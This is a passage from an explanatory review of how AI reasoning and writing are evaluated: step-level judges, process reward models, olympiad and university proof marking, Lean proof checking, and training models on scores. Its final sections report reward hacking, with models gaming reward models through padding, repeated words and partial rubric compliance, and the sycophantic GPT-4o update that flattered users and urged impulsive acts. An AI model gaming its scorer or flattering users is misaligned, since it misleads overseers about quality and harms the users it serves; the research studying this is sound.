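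Entailment checks also treat missing steps differently from the grading study. A conclusion that follows from its premises passes even if a reader would need many intermediate steps to see why. A step that merely repeats a premise also passes, so *Rewarding Novel Deductions* also tests whether each step adds something new. *Beyond Correctness*, a 2025 paper on theorem proving with the same main title as the study of trained raters described earlier, tests whether the valid steps together establish the conclusion.

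### Testing judges on single steps

Where translation into logic isn't practical, model judges still do much of the checking. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested such judges on 450 maths solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. A model rewrote one middle step of each solution so that it no longer followed from the earlier ones. Three judges checked either the steps up to and including the altered one or the whole solution. They also checked the unaltered solutions, which showed how often they raised false alarms.

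| Judge | Bad step caught | Good step flagged | Altered solution flagged | Intact solution flagged | Exact step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

The judges did well when they knew which step to check. Given whole solutions, they flagged about nine in ten of the altered ones, but also about 40% to 55% of the intact ones. Testing them only on altered solutions would have hidden these false alarms. When they named the wrong step, it tended to be too early in the solution. Steps with many mathematical symbols were easier for o4-mini to judge than steps in words.

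Mittal and Arike also deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. The reference rating was 2.2, but it came from GPT-4.1, which had seen the deleted steps. The size of the judges' error is therefore uncertain, and so is how much detail a complete solution needs. All three judges date from 2025 or earlier.

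Newer judges are fairly good at telling whether a text supports a step. On the human-labelled steps in GRACE, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F1 of 81.5 out of 100 for detecting unsupported steps, and GPT-5.4 reached 78.5. Pairs of human annotators agreed on these labels at a kappa of 0.82. This is far better than the 43% agreement on the exact location of the first error in the physics pilot, probably because the GRACE solutions are short and the annotators had the source text in front of them. A list of common error types also helped the judges. Without it, Gemma 4 31B's F1 fell from 77.5 to 68.8.

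### Process reward models

A process reward model scores the steps of a solution instead of only the finished answer. Developers usually train it to judge everything up to a given step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that once a solution contains an error, it is unclear whether later steps that build on it are correct. If the first three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the model places the first error at the third step.

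ProcessBench, a standard test of these models, requires them to find the first wrong step or to say that there isn't one. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains that its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones. A model that locates 60% of the errors and passes 90% of the sound solutions scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 0.72. A model that flagged every solution would score zero. PRMBench, which *GPRM* (2026) describes, also requires models to find all the later errors.

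Training requires a label for each step, and human labels are expensive. A cheaper method has a language model finish the solution many times from a given step and labels the step with the share of attempts that reach the right answer. This can give bad steps high labels. Most models that continued from the invalid step about Ana would still answer "yes", and strong models also repair earlier mistakes and still reach the right answer.

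Sun and colleagues suspect that this explains why process reward models had the same weakness as ordinary judges in their study. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. It caught 91% of the circular solutions and 49% of those with a missing step. Another possible reason is that these models give too little weight to context. In a solution with a missing or misplaced step, each line can look fine by itself.

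### Reasoning skeletons

Instead of judging each step without a guide, an evaluator can write down what any good solution must establish. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, did this for ReasoningMath-Plus, a set of 150 maths and logic problems. Each problem has a "minimal reasoning skeleton" of 2 to 10 assertions that are enough to reach the answer. The model can word its solution freely, and Gemini 3 Pro marks each step as valid or invalid by comparing it with the skeleton. The score is then

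$$S = \max\left(0,\ \frac{10}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i - P_{\text{length}} - P_{\text{error}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of steps in the solution and $v_i$ is 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one. $P_{\text{length}}$ is a penalty of up to 3 points for having more or fewer steps than the reference. $P_{\text{error}}$ takes off up to 5 points for the first error, with larger deductions for earlier ones, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

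The length penalty is hard to justify for a test of reasoning. If the reference has five steps and a model writes seven, all valid, the solution gets about 7.6 out of 10. If the first of the seven steps contains a mistake, the score falls to about 1.2, even if the other six are valid.

This affects one of the study's main findings. Of 996 solutions with the right answer, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less, and the researchers call these "lucky guesses". Some may be guesses, but others could be mostly sound solutions with an early slip and a few extra steps. In the physics study, a third of the errors in solutions with right answers were in abandoned or repaired lines of thought.

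The skeletons also lowered the judge's agreement with human graders. Three annotators with degrees in mathematics or related fields graded the solutions. The judge's weighted kappa with them was 0.436 when it used the skeletons and 0.608 when it had only the problem and the correct answer. A process reward model trained on labels from the judge without skeletons reached 0.568. The researchers suggest that a judge without a skeleton is better at recognising valid approaches that the skeleton doesn't include.

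That is plausible, but the result is surprising because the annotators gave up to 7 of their 10 points for covering the skeleton's steps. They gave the other 3 for the right answer, which may have favoured the judge that focused on the answer.

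## Written proofs and proof checkers

Mathematics competitions have long given marks for the argument as well as the answer, and many of their problems ask only for a proof. Researchers use this kind of marking to test models that write proofs and models that judge them. The marking depends on the grader's judgement unless the proof is in a formal language, in which case a program can check every step.

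### Marking a proof out of seven

In the leading competitions, markers use a reference solution and a marking scheme to give each proof a whole number of points from 0 to 7. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). A polynomial P has no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term, and every real factor of P with a certain degree k has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a non-real root.

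The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and looks for a contradiction. It reduces the problem to the case where P has degree k + 1, so that leaving out any one root gives one of k + 1 factors of degree k, each with a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients can't be zero, which leaves only k − 1 places, so two factors must have a zero in the same place. Leaving out both corresponding roots then gives a polynomial with two neighbouring zero coefficients, which is impossible if its roots are all real and different.

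The marking scheme gives 1 point for the reduction, and 2 points each for finding the shared place, deducing the neighbouring zeros and proving that they are impossible. A proof that stops after the shared place gets at most 3 points, and one that doesn't justify the reduction gets at most 6. Quoting theorems or trying examples earns no points on its own.

Ma and colleagues' dataset, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six competitions and 435 solutions, one to each problem from each of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the marking schemes from the reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. Five people with competition experience then marked the solutions, giving credit for valid approaches that the schemes didn't cover. For the 41% of solutions that more than one person marked, the marks were within a point of each other 87.5%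 of the time.

### What a model judge needs

Ma and colleagues had six models mark the same solutions with different amounts of help. The table shows the results for o3.

| Help given to o3 | Average error in points | Within one point of the experts | Average mark compared with the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 49.5% | 0.92 too high |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | 0.48 too high |
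| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | 0.38 too low |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | 0.01 too low |

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution, and the other five models did best with the scheme alone. Without either, o3 overscored the worst proofs the most, by about 1.7 points for those that deserved 0 to 2. Taking the median of five runs with both aids reduced the average error only slightly, to 0.93.

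Part of this agreement comes from the judges using the same marking scheme as the experts. When the researchers replaced it with a new scheme, even one generated with the same model and prompt, the marks o3 gave moved further from the experts'. Some judges also favoured their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average and o3's proofs 0.09 points too low.

An imperfect judge can be useful for choosing between proofs. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The best proof for each problem averaged 4.62 points, and the one the judge chose averaged 4.14. A judge that could only label proofs correct or incorrect chose proofs averaging 2.48.

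### Planted errors

The mistakes in ProofBench are ones that models happened to make. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues chose the mistakes themselves. They started with correct solutions to the six 2025 USAMO problems, picked a target mark at random, and added errors that would lower the score to that mark, such as using a lemma without justification. Two experts graded each of the 48 resulting solutions.

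The experts agreed at a weighted kappa of 0.76, with each disagreement weighted by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-point difference. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the experts' marks as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, the models' kappas stayed below 0.70, which the researchers cite as an acceptable minimum for automatic scoring in education. Without these aids, the best model's kappa was 0.53.

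Ospanov and colleagues then tried a method in which the model writes a defence of every mark from 0 to 7 and repeatedly rates the defences for fairness, spending more attempts on the most promising marks. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.46 to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the four models they tried it on, stayed at 0.66. The test used only 48 solutions, so the gap of 0.1 between the experts and the best judge could partly be luck.

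### University-level proofs

For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. Their 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 is a pass. Seven model judges also marked them.

DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. These mistakes largely cancelled out in the total, so its overall pass rate of 72.2% was close to the experts' 67.7%. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

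The judges marked every proof by two standards. The expert standard allowed steps that a specialist would find trivial, while the course-specific standard penalised the use of advanced theorems without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the expert standard and 0.67 under the course-specific one. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the judge's own standard of rigour largely overrides its instructions. The human experts marked only by the expert standard, so there is no human benchmark for the stricter one. Still, the judges' average marks fell only slightly under it, from 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3 Pro's proofs, even though the researchers report that models often relied on advanced theorems.

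A judge can also reject a bad proof for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 888 model-written proofs with expert notes on their errors. Another model compared each judge's explanation with the notes, and its scores agreed with experts' 96.7% of the time. In the table, balanced F1 combines a judge's accuracy on valid and invalid proofs as ProcessBench's F1 score does, but also takes the judge's explanations into account.

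| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0 |

Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts varied, so their test is harder than ordinary marking. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof, but also most of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was stricter and rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too harsh, for example by treating a conventional omission as a real error.

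They also trained a judge on about 2,000 expert annotations, rewarding explanations that matched the experts'. It checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight. On 94 held-out proofs, it had a balanced F1 of 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. These scores count only the verdicts, not the explanations. The proofs were new to the judge, but some of the problems may not have been.

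### The Ramanujan Challenge

In July and August 2026, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues invited the public to prove ten research-level formulas in number theory (*Ramanujan Challenge Results*, 2026). They had privately proved eight of the formulas, and the other two were open conjectures. They received 228 submissions, containing 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of supporting code, and built an automatic pipeline to help mark the submissions.

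The pipeline runs the code and records whether it works. A model then summarises the written proof and the code separately, so neither summary influences the other, and another step lists conflicts between them. Finally, a model judge labels the proof and the code as correct, partial or having major issues. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna as judges, with and without the pipeline. The table combines the results for all three.

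| | Written proofs, judge alone | Written proofs, with pipeline | Code, judge alone | Code, with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human verdicts | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Wrongly labelled correct | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

For code, the judges alone did no better than always answering "partial", and the pipeline improved on this. For written proofs, the pipeline only made the judges stricter. They wrongly labelled fewer proofs as correct, but the share of correct proofs they marked down rose from 28.4% to 35.8%. The human verdicts are an imperfect standard too, because one person marked each part, with help from AI summaries and OpenAI's Codex.

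Formal proofs were simpler to mark. One of the conjectures received a complete proof in the proof checker Lean. For a Lean proof, the reviewer had to inspect the definitions and the statement and confirm that the code compiled without unproved assumptions.

### What a proof checker verifies

In Lean, a statement is a type, which specifies what counts as a proof of it, and a proof is an expression of that type. In the previous section's example of Ana the violinist, "Every violinist reads music" works like a function that takes a proof that someone is a violinist and returns a proof that this person reads music. Given a proof that Ana is a violinist, it returns a proof that she reads music.

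The invalid argument relied on the premise "everyone who reads music attended the workshop". Lean treats this premise as a function that takes a proof that someone reads music, but the argument supplies a proof that Ana attended. The types don't match, so Lean rejects the argument, much as a programming language might reject an attempt to divide a number by a word.

People rarely write out every detail of a formal proof. They use tactics, which are programs that fill in routine steps, and they can have a language model write the rest. Neither has to be reliable, because Lean's kernel, a small program with a fixed set of rules, checks the complete proof expression from scratch. Users therefore have to trust the kernel but not the proof's author. Programmers have also written independent kernels, which can catch a bug in the official one.

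An author can still leave gaps by adding an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or by writing "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean can list every axiom and placeholder that a theorem depends on. In the Ramanujan Challenge, the reviewers judged the code correct in none of the submissions with such gaps and in 58% of the other submissions that used Lean.

Benchmarks can also use a proof checker to score models without a judge. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a problem with its formal statement, and the model passes if Lean accepts its proof. The best model passed 33.5% of these graduate-level tasks in March 2026, and newer models have probably scored higher.

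### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge's proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

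The proof is correct, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described that statement long before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem was exactly this statement.

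Dozens of people compiled the code successfully, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. The checkers used an exported copy, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, researchers at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels also accepted.

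Explaining the proof is taking longer than checking it. The Lean proof is complete. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of several models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still relied on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove outright.

### Whether the formal statement is faithful

A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means the same as the original. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had checked this in advance. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model writes the statement, by asking models to translate 227 theorems from university textbooks into Lean without proving them.

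An agent based on GPT-5.2 could read Lean's error messages and revise its work. Lean accepted 87.2% of its statements as well formed, but only 57.7% also matched the original according to two model judges. Three people reviewed all 67 statements that Lean accepted but that failed the judges' check, and by majority vote confirmed that 54 were wrong.

One of the theorems is that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook implicitly assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but the agent's formal statement doesn't require this. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition without containing the identity, and the formal statement is false. Such errors are easy to miss. One of the model judges gave the statement 10 out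 of 10 for faithfulness, and the three human judges gave it 10, 5 and 2.

A statement that is too weak is more dangerous than a false one. A false statement can't have a valid proof, but a model may easily prove a weak one and appear to have proved the original theorem. Some systems in the study wrote statements that were trivially true. Lean's feedback can also lead a model towards unfaithful translations, since any version that compiles removes the error messages, even if it is unfaithful. On average, access to the feedback raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points came from statements that the judges rejected.

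Newer models make far fewer mistakes. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected 54 compiling statements by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a review by two newer models found real translation errors in only 4 of them. Most of the other rejections were the judge's own mistakes. Suppose a share $e$ of a system's compiling statements are unfaithful, and the judge wrongly accepts a share $m$ of the unfaithful statements and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the faithful ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is then

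$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}$$

If $m$ and $f$ are both 10%, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct when 30% of the statements are unfaithful, but only 8% are correct when 1% are unfaithful. A judge that was useful for testing weak models can therefore become misleading as models improve. The newer models' error rates are still uncertain because nobody reviewed the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted, and because Claude Opus 5.5 did the first stage of a review that included its own work.

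### Whether the proof is clear and useful

Correct proofs can differ greatly in how much they help a reader. Correctness alone hardly predicts which answers people prefer on mathematics websites, as the section on rubrics described. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) measures five properties other than correctness in ProofRank, a benchmark of 382 competition problems.

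To measure conciseness, a model shortens each proof as far as it can without changing the argument, and a program compares the lengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average about 3.5 times as long as necessary. A model judge also compares pairs of proofs on how much calculation they involve and how easy their ideas are to follow.

The other two properties, diversity and adaptivity, concern a model's behaviour over several attempts. For diversity, each model solves a problem four times, and a judge groups the correct proofs by technique. The score is the entropy of the groups, as in the variety measure for creative writing. It is 0 if all four proofs use the same technique, and 0.56 if three use one technique and the fourth uses another. Adaptivity is how often a model produces a correct proof using a method the user requests.

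ProofRank compares two models on a problem only when both solved it correctly, since wrong proofs can be short and simple. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs and used the least calculation, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the most adaptive. Most of the measures were only weakly related to how often a model was right.

Petrov and colleagues consider adaptivity the only quality that is always desirable. A short proof may suit an expert but confuse a student, and a proof with more calculation can be more tedious but more rigorous. The measures therefore help a user choose a model for a particular reader, but they don't show which proof is best.

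### Reasoning outside mathematics

Formal proof requires exact definitions and agreed premises, which most everyday arguments lack. Suppose a café owner reasons that it is raining, so few customers will come, so one waiter is enough. To write this in Lean, someone would have to define "few" and "enough" and add a premise such as "few customers come when it rains". Lean could then check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but not whether the premises are true.

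New information can also overturn an everyday conclusion. If the owner learns that a coach party has booked, one waiter is no longer enough. In the formal version, the original proof would still be valid, because adding a premise never invalidates a proof. The owner was weighing evidence, as people do in most everyday reasoning.

Formal proof works outside mathematics when someone can write an exact specification. According to Lean's website, Amazon Web Services uses Lean for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in a computer system. Engineers model Cedar in Lean, prove that the model has certain security properties, and then test whether the production code behaves the same way. The proofs apply only to the model, so confidence in the production code still depends partly on testing.

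## Training models on the scores

Developers also use scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates them, and the training program makes the above-average answers more likely. For open-ended tasks, the scorer is usually a reward model, a model judge with a rubric, or users. Training on these scores exposes scorer errors that hardly matter when the scorer only ranks finished models.

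### Why training makes an imperfect score worse

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. A model can raise its score by writing better or by exploiting the biases, and training rewards both equally.

Suppose readers give stories with zero, one, two, three and four similes 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 points for style. A reward model trained only on stories with up to two similes might learn that each simile adds 2 points. Its scores for those stories, 0, 2 and 4, are close to the readers' scores. But a language model trained on the reward model's scores will keep adding similes, and a story with four will score 8 although readers give it 0. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage where the score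 keeps rising while true quality falls.

Random scoring errors do less damage. If a scorer's errors vary as much as true quality does, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better, because part of its lead is luck. As training raises the score, true quality therefore also rises, but more slowly. If quality falls, there must be another cause, such as the reward model's mistake about similes.

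### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised language models against these imperfect copies and checked the results with the gold model.

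They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The other method was reinforcement learning. The gold scores followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. The constant $\alpha$ controls the early gains, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the reward model's errors reduce quality. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to that level at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak.

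Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, a common safeguard, had the same effect on quality as stopping training early.

Some newer methods train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are used to estimate true quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality.

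### Stories that all mention the galaxy

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall in creative writing. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, they trained a Qwen model on scores from LitBench's reward model, which had learned from Reddit upvotes. Those scores kept rising over 200 training steps, but the Qwen model's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark, graded by a model judge, peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8.

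By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model scored one story at a time, so it couldn't detect repetition across stories. The reward model never scored the reasoning, but the share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

Models can also learn to raise their scores by writing longer responses. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained with an ordinary reward model wrote responses averaging 1,872 in length, of which 417 was unnecessary explanation or praise of its own work. The two comparison models averaged 58 and 125 of this padding.

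### Rubrics as training rewards

A model can exploit a rubric too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model on difficult HealthBench questions. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

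Claude is an imperfect judge, but if it were always too strict by the same amount, the curve would not fall. Judge error could explain the fall only if it grew as the model's style changed. The trained model's answers had also become more uniform and template-like, which supports the view that they were getting worse.

Part of the problem is that weaker judges give credit too easily. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met, and measured the share that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion.

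A stronger judge doesn't fix a rubric that leaves things out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three-model panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, so longer answers had more chances to score. This is direct evidence of the loss that Spangher and colleagues predicted from ranking stories by stated criteria, though here too the judges were models, not people.

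### The GPT-4o update

User ratings can cause the same problem in a released product. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

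OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could add to the effect in some cases. This was an early assessment, and the account gives no results from removing the changes one at a time, so it's unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

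The update did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The user trial relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it had much the same weakness as the new training signal. Similarly, the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in Arena had pleased voters more than the public version pleased users.

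OpenAI later said that it would test for flattery and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when its metrics look good. The expert testers' impressions can therefore carry some weight against a favourable score.

### Judges that like incoherent prose

Judges can also overrate text that merely sounds literary. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked GPT models to rate the literary quality of short passages out of 10. He started with a plain scene and made it increasingly far-fetched, until some versions were almost total nonsense. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated the nonsense higher, even when they reasoned first. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed how the models rated it.

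Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. Afterwards, he noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", and suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to recognise them. If so, OpenAI had corrected only particular examples, since the underlying preference persisted in later models.

The experiment covers one company's models and has no human comparison. Henry Shevlin, a University of Cambridge researcher who was not involved, doubted that people are very different from the models. Some readers admire obscure prose, but people would need to rate the same passages to allow a comparison with the models.

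Small open models fail a simpler test. In the competence check from *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (discussed in the section on creative writing), judges compared stories with copies whose words were in random order. One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time when asked which was more creative, but the intact story 88% of the time when asked which was better. The researchers suggest that it took "creative" to mean "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. Training a writing model on that judge's creativity verdicts would reward scrambled text.

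### Do judges and writers form a closed loop?

Some researchers worry that judge models favour the predictable prose that post-trained models write. If post-training gives judge models and writing models the same preferences, training the writing models on the judges' scores could make prose more predictable with each generation.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested part of this claim on 7-billion-parameter models from two open families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. It collected 1,389 stories written for ten prompts by models at successive stages of post-training, and measured predictability by how surprising each token was to a model from the other family. Post-training made OLMo-2's stories 7% to 9% less surprising per token and Zephyr's 24% to 25% less.

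The model at each stage also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, in both orders. The researchers estimated how much a story's predictability increased its chance of being chosen, holding length fixed. When judges were asked which story was better, post-training did not raise any judge's preference for the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point. With only ten prompts, the true increase could be as much as about 2.7 points on an average pair and 5 on the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's original preference was only about 2.6 points, so the data don't rule out a doubling.

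The study is good evidence that post-training can change a model's writing much more than its taste. It can't show whether larger models behave the same way. Each pair also contained stories from different training stages, so it is hard to separate a judge's preference for predictable writing from a preference for writing from a particular stage. No judge read stories by models from its own family, where a shared taste would matter most.

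The study also didn't train any writer on a judge's verdicts, so it didn't test the loop itself. Even if the judge's preferences never changed, a small preference for predictable prose would push the writer the same way at every training step. The galactic stories show how far a fixed scorer can push a writer, although that scorer had learned from people's votes. Some of the predictability may also come from people's preferences, since earlier research traced part of it to human preference data that favour familiar text.

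Heilig's results suggest that a judge's errors don't necessarily favour predictable prose. Training on a judge's scores may push a model towards whatever the judge overrates, which could be familiar phrasing, obscure imagery or length. To test for a loop, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on a model judge's scores and the other on human choices, then compare the variety of their stories and have readers rate them blind.

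### Remedies

More human labels generally make a reward model harder to exploit. In the 2022 experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and results improved with more data after that. But correcting known faults may not be enough. Baldo and colleagues also trained a model to reply as a counsellor, and found 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. To discourage these habits, they added about 15,000 training pairs to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the next counselling model exploited it in mostly different ways. The researchers built the new pairs automatically, so fresh human comparisons of the latest outputs might still work better. As the GPT-4o update showed, the people making those comparisons would also need to judge more than whether an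 answer pleased them.

A second judge kept out of training shows when to stop, though it doesn't improve the reward. The training judge's score seldom shows this, because it tends to keep rising to the end. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much per input token as GPT-4o-mini, so Yang and colleagues used it only for periodic checks. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

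Developers can also combine several scorers, as in the judge panels described earlier. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists ensembles of reward models among the usual remedies, but according to the title of a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many exploitable errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same, so the two judges seem to share weaknesses. The three-company panel only evaluated the models, so the study doesn't show how well a panel would work as the training reward.

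Other methods change the score during training. Yang and colleagues randomly dropped 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no single criterion earned points every time. Baldo and colleagues had GLM 5.2 read samples of the writer's output every five steps and describe suspicious habits that the reward model seemed to favour. A judge then deducted points from answers that showed these habits. The table gives scores from outside judges, on a different scale for each task.

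| Task | Remedy | Best score without remedy | Late average without remedy | Late average with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Changing penalties | 58.9 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Counselling | Changing penalties | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
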